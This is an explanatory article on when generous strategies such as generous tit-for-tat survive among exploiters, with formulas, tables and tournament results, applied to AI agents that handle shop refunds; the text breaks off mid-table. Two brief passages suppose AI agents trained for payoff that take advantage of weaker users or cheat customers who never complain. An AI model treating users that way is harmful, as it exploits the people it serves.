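# When generous strategies survive among exploiters, and whether those conditions hold for AI agents dealing with people

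## Generous strategies, exploiters and the case that generosity will be squeezed out

In game theory, a player with a generous strategy starts repeated dealings by cooperating, and sometimes cooperates even with a partner who has just defected, or withheld cooperation. An exploiter takes the benefit of another player's cooperation without returning it whenever that is to the exploiter's advantage. For more than forty years, mathematicians, biologists and economists have studied when generous strategies can survive among exploiters, mostly with animals and people in mind. The question now also matters for AI agents, which are software systems that act for a company or a person and deal with many strangers, some of whom will exploit them if they can.

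An AI agent handling refunds for an online shop might get a message from a customer who says a cup arrived cracked and attaches a suspicious-looking photo. The agent can pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. If the crack is real, a quick refund probably keeps the customer. If the photo is fake, a refund loses the shop money and teaches the customer that the trick works. Human sellers already face this choice. Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange* describes how Wang Qiang, who owns a craft shop in Xi'an, ran a buyer's photo of a cracked cup through a detection tool, which classified it as AI-generated.

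In this example, the customer is the user, the AI system is the agent, and the shop is the principal, meaning the company or person the agent acts for, who bears the cost when someone exploits the agent. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. A principal can also be a private person whose agent shops or pays bills, but the law is less settled in that case. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security institute, asks who should bear the loss when such an agent falls for a fraudster.

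Shops offer lenient refunds to win loyal customers, but these policies have also made fraud easier, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *The rise of AI generated damage claims*. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* reports that Forter, which has a commercial interest because it sells fraud prevention, calls AI-generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse. Still, most returns are honest. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* cites an industry estimate that about 9% of US returns in 2025 were fraudulent.

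### The donation game

The usual model for such situations is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

The donation game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b larger than c. Two cooperators earn b − c each, a lone cooperator loses c while the defector gains b, and two defectors earn nothing (*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, 2026). With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

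| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting saves a player the cost of 1 whatever the other player does, so if the two meet only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) explains that repetition changes this because a player who expects further rounds may earn more in the long run by keeping the relationship good. Cooperation that depends on the same two parties meeting again is called direct reciprocity.

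The cracked cup example fits this game only roughly. A replacement cup costs the shop the wholesale price and is worth more than that to an honest buyer, so b exceeds c. Cash paid on a false claim only transfers money from the shop to the user. The two sides also have different moves. The shop cooperates by paying on trust, and the user cooperates by claiming honestly and coming back to buy again.

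### Four strategies

Most of the theory relies on a few strategies that can be described by two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates and the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the last round, but for these strategies the player's own last move makes no difference.

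The two simplest strategies are to always cooperate and to always defect, and the second is the simplest kind of exploitation. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q, the forgiveness rate. The table gives average earnings per round over a long series of rounds without mistakes, again for b = 3 and c = 1, with q set to one third as an example.

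| Strategy | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Earns against its own kind | Earns against always defect | Always defect earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | always | always | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Always defect | never | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | always | never | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GTFT (q = 1/3) | always | one time in three | 2 | −1/3 | 1 |

If players never make mistakes, these figures favour tit-for-tat over GTFT, since it does as well with cooperative partners and loses only the first round to an exploiter. But suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. The other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and the two take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern, perhaps for the worse. Over time all four outcomes in the payoff table become equally common. *Duality between cooperation and defection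 in the presence of tit-for-tat* (2017) gives the resulting average payoff as (b − c)/2 for any error rate above zero, which here is 1 per round instead of 2. A GTFT player can end the cycle of retaliation by cooperating after a defection.

GTFT loses something by forgiving, because an exploiter collects 3 from it in one round out of three, an average of 1 per round. The exploiter would earn 2 per round by cooperating, so at this forgiveness rate, exploiting a generous player is a bad plan for anyone who expects to meet that player many more times. If the forgiveness rate q rises to 1, GTFT always cooperates and the exploiter earns 3 per round.

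### Selection, and what plays its part for AI agents

Evolutionary game theory asks which strategies become common when players tend to copy whatever earns more. Nowak's model is typical. Each player in a population meets others and collects payoffs. Then each looks at one other player, picked at random as a role model, and may adopt that player's strategy. When every player picks one partner per generation, the probability of copying is

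1 / (1 + exp[−β(π_R − π_F)/2]),

where π_R is the role model's payoff, π_F is the player's own, and β is the intensity of selection. With β = 0 the player tosses a coin. With β = 1 a player copies a role model who is two points ahead about 73% of the time, and with β = 10 practically always. A few players ignore role models and try a strategy at random, which keeps up the supply of new ones. An older and simpler formulation, which *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat* uses, lets a strategy's share of the population grow in proportion to its lead over the average payoff.

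In a population split evenly between players who always cooperate and exploiters who always defect, the cooperators average 0.5 per round and the exploiters 1.5. Players copy the strategy that earns more, so defection spreads and everyone's earnings fall toward zero. If GTFT players with q = 1/3 replace the unconditional cooperators and interactions are long, GTFT averages about 0.83 and the exploiters 0.5, so generosity spreads. But when nine in ten players are exploiters, GTFT averages −0.1 and the exploiters 0.1, so generosity dies out. The two strategies earn the same when GTFT players make up a quarter of the population.

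In Nowak's simulations, reciprocating players that had beaten exploiters usually lost their dominance later because they gradually became too lenient. When nearly everyone cooperates, strict and lenient players earn almost the same, so selection barely favors either and the population can shift by chance toward unconditional cooperation. Biologists use the term "neutral drift" for random change among strategies that earn the same.

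Several processes can make a strategy more common among AI agents, even though the agents don't breed. The closest match is retraining, in which a developer scores past dealings and adjusts the model so that high-scoring conduct becomes more frequent. A principal can get a similar result in an afternoon by changing the agent's instructions, for instance by lowering the sum it may refund without asking a human. Principals also replace one company's product with another's. When customers leave a stingy shop for one that is easier to deal with, the second shop's way of treating people governs more dealings, even if nobody has copied it.

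What counts as a high payoff depends on who selects the agents. A refund agent would become stingier even without exploiters if its principal scored it on how little it pays out. It might become more generous if it were scored on how many customers are still buying a year later.

The analogy with evolution is loose in other ways too. *Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas* notes that many models treat imitation as the main way players learn, although players also learn from their own experience. Designers can also look ahead, run a trial, and choose a strategy that no one has used before. They can keep a generous policy through a bad quarter because they expect later gains, or scrap it before anyone has abused it. A developer whose model serves thousands of shops can change how all those agents behave in one release, which has no good counterpart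 in a model where players revise their strategies one at a time. So a result about selection describes a pressure on AI agents that designers may anticipate or resist.

### The drift argument

The drift argument is that losses to exploiting users lead companies and training to make AI agents steadily less generous. (This is unrelated to neutral drift, which carried players toward more leniency in Nowak's simulations.) *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) contains an early version. It reports that people playing online games for money exploited cooperative AI agents more than they exploited cooperative humans. Those agents imitated choices that people had made earlier, but the paper suggests that future machines may learn from their own dealings with people and may offer less cooperation if they learn to expect less.

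In that version, the change happens through training. Jurgis Karpus, the first author, raised the other version, in which a designer makes the change on purpose, in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021). He asked whether a polite self-driving car should become more aggressive in order to be useful if drivers will not let it in from a side road.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

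1. People exploit generous machines.
2. Principals, or the training process, register the losses.
3. The response is to reduce generosity.
4. Nothing pushes back with enough force to stop the decline.

Karpus and colleagues provide direct evidence that people exploit machines, and add that people who hear that AI is benevolent by default may find it easier to take advantage of it. But they deliberately used one-shot games, because repetition would have introduced reputation and responses to past behaviour. Ophelia Deroy, a senior author, expects people to exploit a robot that will be "cooperative no matter what". That description fits always cooperate but not GTFT, which withholds help after two in three defections at the forgiveness rate used above.

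Principals may not notice the losses. When a fake photo works, the shop records the claim as honest, so it can count mainly the exploiters it caught. The gains from generosity are at least as hard to see, since few customers explain that they came back because of last year's refund. A principal who notices losses more readily than gains will cut generosity too far, and one who notices neither will leave it unchanged.

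A company that has noticed its losses also doesn't have to become less generous to everyone. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes sellers losing money to false refund claims and a tool meant to detect the fake images. A shop with a good detector can refuse the false claims and keep paying everyone else promptly, but a shop with a poor one will refuse honest customers too.

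The evolutionary results bear mainly on the premise that nothing pushes back. In the calculation above, GTFT players lost to every exploiter they met but still did better overall whenever they made up more than a quarter of the population. Losses to exploiters therefore do not prove that a company would earn more by abandoning cooperation, though they might prove that it should forgive less. In a world without mistakes, tit-for-tat would have beaten the exploiters by a wider margin than GTFT did, and a principal could have cut q to zero without losing anything. The reason to keep forgiveness above zero has to come from something else, such as mistakes that need repairing or users who can leave.

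Six conditions recur in the research on when generous strategies hold their own, and each may or may not be present where AI agents deal with people:

- Help is cheap, so that the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is low.
- The same two parties will probably meet again; the chance of this after any given round is the continuation probability δ, or shadow of the future.
- Reputations are usable, which allows indirect reciprocity, cooperation that lasts because third parties reward those with a good name.
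- Exploiters are few.
- Players have partner choice, the freedom to leave one partner for a better one; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of Interactions and Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that forming new ties can help cooperation.
- Noise stays tolerable, both execution errors (an intended act fails) and perception errors (the other side observes an act wrongly).

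## Mathematical analysis: how much forgiveness pays when mistakes happen

Mistakes are one reason to forgive, even when they are very rare. The mathematics of repeated games shows how much forgiveness they justify.

### The error spiral

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Anna and Ben, have been cooperating. In round 2 Anna means to cooperate but fails.

| Round | Anna | Ben | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
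| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | both are on good terms |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | Anna makes a mistake |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | each copies the other's last move |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | each copies the other's last move |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | each copies the other's last move |

From round 3 on, both players follow their rule perfectly but never return to mutual cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 3 − 1 = 2 over two rounds, instead of the 4 each would earn from mutual cooperation.

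Only another mistake breaks the pattern. If the player who is due to retaliate cooperates by accident, both cooperate again. If the player who is due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until one cooperates by accident, which restarts the alternation. When mistakes in the two directions are equally likely, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, for an average payoff of 1 per round.

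Rarer mistakes don't raise this average, because they make every phase last longer, including the bad ones. Consistent with this, Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance drops drastically even when mistakes are arbitrarily rare.

Ben would do better by ignoring the mistake. If each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, retaliating in round 3 starts a sequence of 3, −1, 3, −1 that is worth about 11 points. Cooperating in round 3 earns him 2 points in every round from then on, which is worth 20. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use this point to show that tit-for-tat is not stable once players make mistakes, because the best reply to a tit-for-tat player who has just defected is to cooperate.

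### The long-run cooperation rate

Take a strategy with forgiveness rate q that cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates. Two players who both use it cooperate equally often in the long run; call that share of rounds x. A player can cooperate in the next round in two ways, after a cooperation (probability px) or after a defection (probability q(1 − x)). In the long run x no longer changes, so

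x = px + q(1 − x), which gives x = q / (1 − p + q).

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives the general formula for two players with different strategies, and it reduces to this one when the strategies are the same. For perfect tit-for-tat, with p = 1 and q = 0, the formula gives 0/0 because, without mistakes, the outcome depends entirely on how the two players began.

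Mistakes change p and q. If 1% of intended acts turn into their opposite, tit-for-tat has p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, so its cooperation rate is 0.01/0.02, or 50%. A GTFT player with a forgiveness rate of one third also has p = 0.99. After a defection, it cooperates on purpose about 33% of the time and by accident about 0.7% of the time, so q is about 0.337. Its cooperation rate is then 0.337/0.347, or about 97%.

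If both players forgive a defection with probability q, each defection provokes another with probability 1 − q, so one mistake leads to about 1/q defections, including the mistake itself. At q = 1/3, that is about three defections per mistake, so a mistake rate of 1% produces a defection rate of about 3%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other forgiveness rates. The last column ignores mistakes.

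| Forgiveness rate q | Cooperation between two such players | Each earns per round | Always defect earns against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 1.83 | 0.3 |
| 1/3 | 97.1% | 1.94 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 98.5% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.98 | 3 |

Most of the gain comes from raising the forgiveness rate, q, from 0 to 0.1, while the amount that exploiters collect grows in proportion to q. The best rate depends on how many exploiters there are. If one partner in ten always defects and the rest use the same GTFT strategy, average earnings over long interactions peak at a forgiveness rate of about 0.41. If half the partners always defect, they peak at about 0.12. Even then, forgiving nothing is a poor choice, because the other half would spend much of their time punishing one another for accidents.

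Tit-for-tat does even worse when most mistakes are accidental defections, and it is easier to fail to help than to help by accident. If accidental defections are ten times as common as accidental cooperation, the formula gives tit-for-tat a cooperation rate of 1/11, about 9%. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves note that its payoff can fall to that of mutual defection. The GTFT pair still cooperates 97% of the time because it doesn't need an accidental cooperation to start cooperating again.

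### The ceiling on forgiveness

Those calculations assume that exploiters always defect. Many exploiters will cooperate if that gives them a higher payoff, so a generous player also has to consider how its forgiveness affects their incentives.

Consider a partner who is deciding whether to cooperate with a (p, q) player in the current round. Cooperating costs c now. It also raises the chance that the player cooperates in the next round from q to p, and that cooperation is worth b to the partner, provided there is a next round, which has probability δ. Nothing later depends on the choice, because the player reacts only to the last move. So cooperating is worthwhile only if

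δ(p − q) ≥ c/b.

GTFT has p = 1, so the most it can forgive is

q = 1 − c/(δb).

At this rate the partner earns the same by cooperating or defecting, and above it the partner earns more by defecting. For b = 3 and c = 1, the ceiling is as follows.

| Continuation probability δ | Average number of rounds | Highest forgiveness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | none |

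The middle row can be checked by hand. Against a GTFT player who forgives a third of defections, a partner who always defects earns 3 in the first round and an average of 1 in each later round. With one later round expected, the total is 4, the same as a partner who always cooperates would earn. At δ = 0.3, even tit-for-tat fails, because a single defection earns 3 while steady cooperation earns an average of only 2.86 over the whole relationship. A shop whose customers rarely return therefore can't make honesty more profitable for them than cheating, even if it never forgives.

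The ceiling also shows how generosity could shrink without any increase in the number of exploiters. If δ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, perhaps because customers had started to switch shops more often, the highest safe forgiveness rate would fall from 63% to 33%. (With unequal players, the b and c that matter here are the partner's own.)

Mistakes lower the ceiling on forgiveness because cooperating no longer guarantees cooperation in return. At δ = 0.9, execution errors in 1% of the GTFT player's acts lower it from 0.63 to 0.62. If the player instead misread 10% of its partner's acts, the ceiling would fall to about 0.54.

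Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, prove that trying something more elaborate than always defecting doesn't help an opponent. They define a partner strategy as one that never defects first and ensures that, if the opponent's conduct leaves the player with less than the reward for mutual cooperation, the opponent gets less than that reward too. For GTFT in the donation game, their conditions reduce to q < 1 − c/(δb). The result holds against every opponent, however long its memory, as long as neither side makes mistakes.

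The same paper implies that a GTFT player never earns more than its partner. It protects itself by making exploitation less profitable than cooperation. A principal who wanted an AI agent to do at least as well as every user it met would have to reject GTFT. Hilbe and colleagues show that when δ is below 1, an agent that meets this standard can never be the first to cooperate, so two of them would never start cooperating.

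### Molander's result for other payoffs

In the donation game, defecting saves the same cost c whatever the other player does, which is not true of other prisoner's dilemmas. In general, a player earns T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which made tit-for-tat famous, used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

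Two kinds of exploitation now need separate checks. In an endless series, a partner who always defects against GTFT earns qT + (1 − q)P per round, which is no better than R as long as q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P). A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns T in one round and then qR + (1 − q)S in the next. The two together are no better than 2R as long as q ≤ (2R − S − T)/(R − S). Molander's level of generosity, as Núñez Rodríguez and Neves report it, is the smaller of the two limits:

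q = min{(2R − S − T)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 for the alternating partner and 1/2 for the one who always defects, so the smaller of the two, 1/3, applies. A strategy close to this one later won a well-known simulated contest among 100 strategies. In the donation game both limits equal 1 − c/b, which is also the ceiling for an endless series.

The alternating partner matters here because defecting some of the time can earn more than always defecting. At q = 0.4, a player who always defects earns 2.6 per round, less than the 3 from cooperating, but one who defects every other round earns 3.1. A shop that set its leniency by looking only at customers who always make false claims could miss a customer who mixes false claims with honest ones.

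### Mistakes in acting and mistakes in seeing

An AI agent may approve a refund that the payment system then fails to send. This is an execution error, and both sides will be able to see from the records what happened. Or the agent may mistake a real photo of a cracked cup for a fake. This is a perception error, and the user knows the claim was honest while the agent believes it was not.

A GTFT player can cope with both execution errors and misread acts, because it responds only to what it sees and sometimes forgives a defection. If 1% of acts are misread, a GTFT pair with q = 1/3 cooperates about 98% of the time. This is slightly more than with execution errors, because the players immediately forgive a third of the defections they wrongly think they saw. Other strategies can recover from mistakes without regularly forgiving defections, but their success depends more on the kind of mistake.

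**Contrite tit-for-tat**, which Boerlijst and colleagues trace to a 1986 book by Robert Sugden, keeps track of each player's standing. Cooperating puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts a player in bad standing, unless it was justified retaliation, meaning that the player was in good standing and the other was not. The strategy defects only when its user is in good standing and the partner is not.

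If Anna and Ben both use this rule and Anna defects by mistake, she falls into bad standing. In the next round she cooperates and Ben defects, which his good standing allows. Her cooperation restores her standing, so both cooperate in the round after that. There are only two defections in total, including the mistake, and Ben recovers his loss.

A perception error ruins this arrangement because the players no longer agree about who is at fault. Suppose Anna cooperates but Ben thinks she defected. He defects and considers it justified. She sees his defection as unprovoked, so she retaliates in the following round, but by then he has gone back to cooperating because he believes the matter is settled. Now he sees her defection as unprovoked, and they go on alternating defections as two tit-for-tat players would.

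Contrition also depends on the partner sharing the convention. If a tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against a contrite player, the contrite player retaliates, the tit-for-tat player responds in kind, and the two keep retaliating. This may help explain the results of *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995), which compared remedies in tournaments and simulations. The paper found generous tit-for-tat highly effective among players who had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat even more effective among players who had. People dealing with an AI agent for the first time are probably like the players who had not adapted.

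**Win-stay, lose-shift**, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S), so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round. Nowak and Sigmund (1993, *Nature*) reported that it did unexpectedly well in simulations.

When one of two such players defects by mistake, that player does well and defects again, while the other does badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation. The pair returns to cooperation just as reliably if one player misreads the other's cooperation as a defection, and in either case the players don't need to agree on who was to blame.

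Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against always defect. It treats mutual defection as a bad result and switches back to cooperation, so the defector exploits it every second round. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection and so is exploited only every third round.

The table compares the strategies for b = 3 and c = 1, with two players of the same kind in the middle columns.

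| Strategy | Defections after one execution error | Defections after one perception error | Earns per round against always defect | Always defect earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | no end until another error | no end until another error | 0 | 0 |
| GTFT (q = 1/3) | about 3 | about 2 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | no end until another error | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 3 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
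| Prudent Pavlov | 5 | 5 | −1/3 | 1 |

Each of these repair methods has a drawback. Contrite tit-for-tat gives exploiters nothing after the first round, but it fails when players misread each other. The strategies that still work when that happens all let exploiters keep gaining something.

Win-stay, lose-shift also works under narrower conditions. An exploiter collects b/2 per round from it, so cooperating with it earns at least as much only if b is at least 2c. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives the same condition for it to be an equilibrium in an endless game. When relationships can end, the conditions in Hilbe and colleagues require δ to exceed c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the running example; tit-for-tat needs only 1/3. Starting from an even split with always defect, win-stay, lose-shift spreads only if b is more than 3c. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak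 (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, derived the same threshold for weak selection and found that it falls to 2c if tit-for-tat players are present to displace the exploiters first.

Win-stay, lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it does well and so keeps defecting. This protects a population by stopping unconditional cooperators from spreading unchecked, but an AI agent that followed the strategy would cheat the users who never complain.

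Win-stay, lose-shift also does not correct mistakes when players alternate, as Imhof and colleagues note. Customers and agents can take turns in this way: a customer files a claim, the agent responds, and the customer then decides whether to buy again. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, all stable cooperative strategies that remember only the last round must randomise in alternating play, cooperating after mutual defection with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. Contrite tit-for-tat remains stable in alternating play if the mistakes are execution errors. That result does not cover it because a player's standing can depend on who started a quarrel many rounds ago.

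### Every equilibrium of the simple kind

The ceiling describes one set of strategies that partners have no reason to exploit. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, found all the others among reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move. Their theorem covers endless games with any finite number of actions, provided that each player's payoff is a sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the partner's. The donation game is of this type. With its two actions, a strategy is an equilibrium, when both players use it, in three cases:

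- p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b. The players always cooperate with each other and forgive no more than the ceiling allows.
- q = p − c/b. The partner earns the same whatever the partner does.
- q = 0 and p ≤ c/b. The players always defect against each other, and a cooperative act brings too little in return to be worth its cost.

(In the cases at either end of the list, the players must also open with the move that they go on to repeat, if their opening affects the long run.)

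The proof uses the fact that, in games of this type, long-run payoffs depend only on how often each player takes each action. However complicated an opponent's strategy is, an opponent who cooperates at random with the same frequency would produce the same payoffs for both sides. It is therefore enough to check the two extremes, an opponent who always cooperates and one who always defects.

Boerlijst and colleagues had earlier studied strategies with q = p − c/b, which they called equalizers. A GTFT player exactly at the ceiling is one of them. It guarantees every partner b − c per round, so a partner has no reason either to exploit it or to treat it well. In simulations of a game with three actions, Lesigang and colleagues found that equalizers were easier to invade than any other class of equilibrium.

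That third action is moderate help, which costs less and gives less than full help. Suppose full help costs 1 and gives 3, while moderate help costs 0.5 and gives 2. Their conditions then allow a player to answer every complete refusal with moderate help, because a partner who always refused would get 2 per round, no more than from full cooperation. After moderate help, the player may return to full help up to half the time. This suggests that a shop, instead of approving one doubtful claim in three at random, could give every doubtful claimant something smaller, such as store credit, and so treat identical claims alike.

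### Why no strategy is safe from every invasion

An equilibrium only guarantees that nobody gains by switching alone. Evolutionary stability adds a condition for newcomers that do as well against the established strategy as it does against itself. The established strategy must do better against such newcomers than they do against each other. Otherwise they can accumulate by neutral drift.

García and van Veelen (2016) state in *In and out of equilibrium I* that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable. This is because a strategy has to specify what to do in every situation, but two players who never make mistakes meet only a few of those situations. A newcomer whose strategy differs only in the others earns exactly the same. For example, tit-for-tat players never defect first, so a newcomer who always cooperates, even after a defection, behaves just as they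 do.

Suppose a population mixes tit-for-tat players with unconditional cooperators, dealings are long, and b = 3 and c = 1. An exploiter earns 3 per round from each unconditional cooperator and almost nothing from tit-for-tat players, while everyone else earns 2 per round. An exploiter therefore does better than the others once unconditional cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population. This threshold is again 1 − c/b, so the ceiling on forgiveness applies to a population's average as well as to a single player. A strict player can protect itself from exploitation but can't stop the players around it from becoming too lenient.

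García and van Veelen's later paper, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the general result that for every Nash equilibrium there are sequences of newcomers that would destabilise it. With an unlimited range of strategies, populations move from one equilibrium to another, and the level of cooperation changes as they move.

Mistakes weaken this result somewhat, because they create situations that would otherwise never occur and so reveal hidden differences between strategies. Boerlijst and colleagues show that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if relationships can end and execution errors are rare. Perception errors remove this stability. Prudent Pavlov withstands both kinds of error, but it is stable only if one defection followed by two rounds of mutual defection earns less than three rounds of cooperation. In the running example, this requires δ above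 about 0.37.

When GTFT's forgiveness is below the ceiling, mistakes make it easier for more lenient strategies to displace it. With execution errors in 1% of acts, two GTFT players with q = 1/3 each earn 1.94 per round in an infinitely repeated game. An unconditional cooperator playing against GTFT earns 1.96, because it never answers a defection with another. Mistakes therefore make selection favour leniency, which could otherwise spread only by chance, until average forgiveness reaches the ceiling and exploiters can invade.

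Exploiters aren't secure either. Always defect is evolutionarily stable when players make rare mistakes, yet populations of defectors did not last in the simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues. Newcomers arrived in small groups, and even though they cooperated with one another only a little, that was enough for them to grow.

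## Simulated populations: how generous strategies spread and how they are lost

Whether a few cooperative newcomers can increase in number among defectors depends on the other strategies in the population. Researchers can use equations to track two or three strategies at a time, but to study larger mixtures they write the strategies as computer programs and have them play each other.

### Tournaments

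In 1979 Robert Axelrod invited experts on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that would play it. He received 14 and added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Two programs that cooperated throughout a match would therefore score 600 points each, and two that defected throughout would score 200 each.

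Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament with an average of 504 points per match. The eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places, and the best of the others averaged 401. But Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and found that the order within the top eight depended largely on two opponents, which Axelrod had called kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them, while every other program in the top eight scored 310 or less against at least one.

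Rapoport and colleagues then changed the format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sending the group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. When only the top eight played each other, tit-for-tat tied for last.

Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, written by people who knew the results of the first, and its matches varied in length. Tit-for-tat won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving program code to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, averaging 2.88 points per round. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of alternating or mutual defection, and every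 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile.

The programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average. When Knight and colleagues made 1% of moves go wrong, cooperation fell to 65%. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth place but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than the average program.

That result is weak evidence against generosity, because none of the 63 authors had planned for errors and GTFT was not among the entries. *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993) describes a later version of the tournament program with adjustable noise. GTFT did well in the noisy tournaments Axelrod ran with Wu. Rapoport and colleagues note that tit-for-tat also failed to win a tournament that Bendor, Kramer and Stout published in 1991. That tournament included noise, and strategies that were more cooperative than their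 partners did well in it.

Knight and colleagues included generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) in one of their error-free tournaments, which added newer strategies to the original 63. A close relative of GTFT came first with 2.834 points per round, GTFT with a forgiveness rate of about one third came third with 2.819, and tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812. The gaps are small, but they suggest that a strategy loses few points by being generous when most opponents reciprocate.

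The largest error-free tournament had 272 strategies, and optimisation algorithms had trained most of the leading ones. These trained strategies cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker opponents. A company that trains an AI agent purely for payoff could similarly end up with one that treats capable users well and takes advantage of the rest.

### Defectors first, generous players last

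In an evolving population, unlike in a tournament with one copy of each entry, successful strategies become more common and so change the mix of opponents that everyone faces. Nowak and Sigmund simulated this in 1992 with 100 strategies, which had randomly chosen values of p and q and began with equal shares of the population. In every generation, each strategy's share was multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* describe the phases that followed, using Axelrod's payoffs.

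Players with random values of p and q cooperate about half the time, whether their partner always defects or always cooperates. At the start, always defecting therefore earns about 3 points per round, and always cooperating earns about 1.5. Defectors spread and unconditional cooperators die out, which leaves the defectors with fewer players to exploit.

**Near tit-for-tat players displace defectors.** Suppose a few players with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01 survive. Each earns 0.99 points per round against a defector, while defectors earn 1 point from each other. The survivors average 2.25 points among themselves, so they do better than the defectors once they make up about 0.8% of the population.

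GTFT takes over because a GTFT player with p = 0.99 and q = 1/3 earns 2.92 against a near tit-for-tat player, while near tit-for-tat players earn 2.25 against each other. More generous variants then replace less generous ones until q reaches 1/3, which is Molander's level for these payoffs.

Strict players had to displace the defectors before GTFT could spread. GTFT started with too small a share of the population to displace them itself. With these payoffs, it would have needed about 34%.

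The outcome also depends on which strategies are available. According to the lecture notes, if always-defect can invade the available strategy closest to the best level of generosity, defectors return and the whole sequence starts again. The notes also report that with rare mutations and changed payoffs, tit-for-tat sometimes fails to suppress defectors.

An AI developer can skip these phases by releasing a generous agent to many shops at once. Simple algebra is enough to calculate how large GTFT's initial population must be.

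### How many generous players it takes

Let f be the share of GTFT players in a population, with everyone else always defecting. In an endless donation game without errors, a GTFT player earns b − c per round from its own kind and loses qc against a defector. A defector earns qb from a GTFT player and nothing from another defector. GTFT earns more on average if

f(b − c) − (1 − f)qc > fqb.

Collecting the terms in f gives f(b − c)(1 − q) > qc, so generosity spreads when

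f > qc / ((b − c)(1 − q)).

For b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold rises steeply with the forgiveness rate.

| Forgiveness rate q | Share of GTFT players needed to beat always defect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% |
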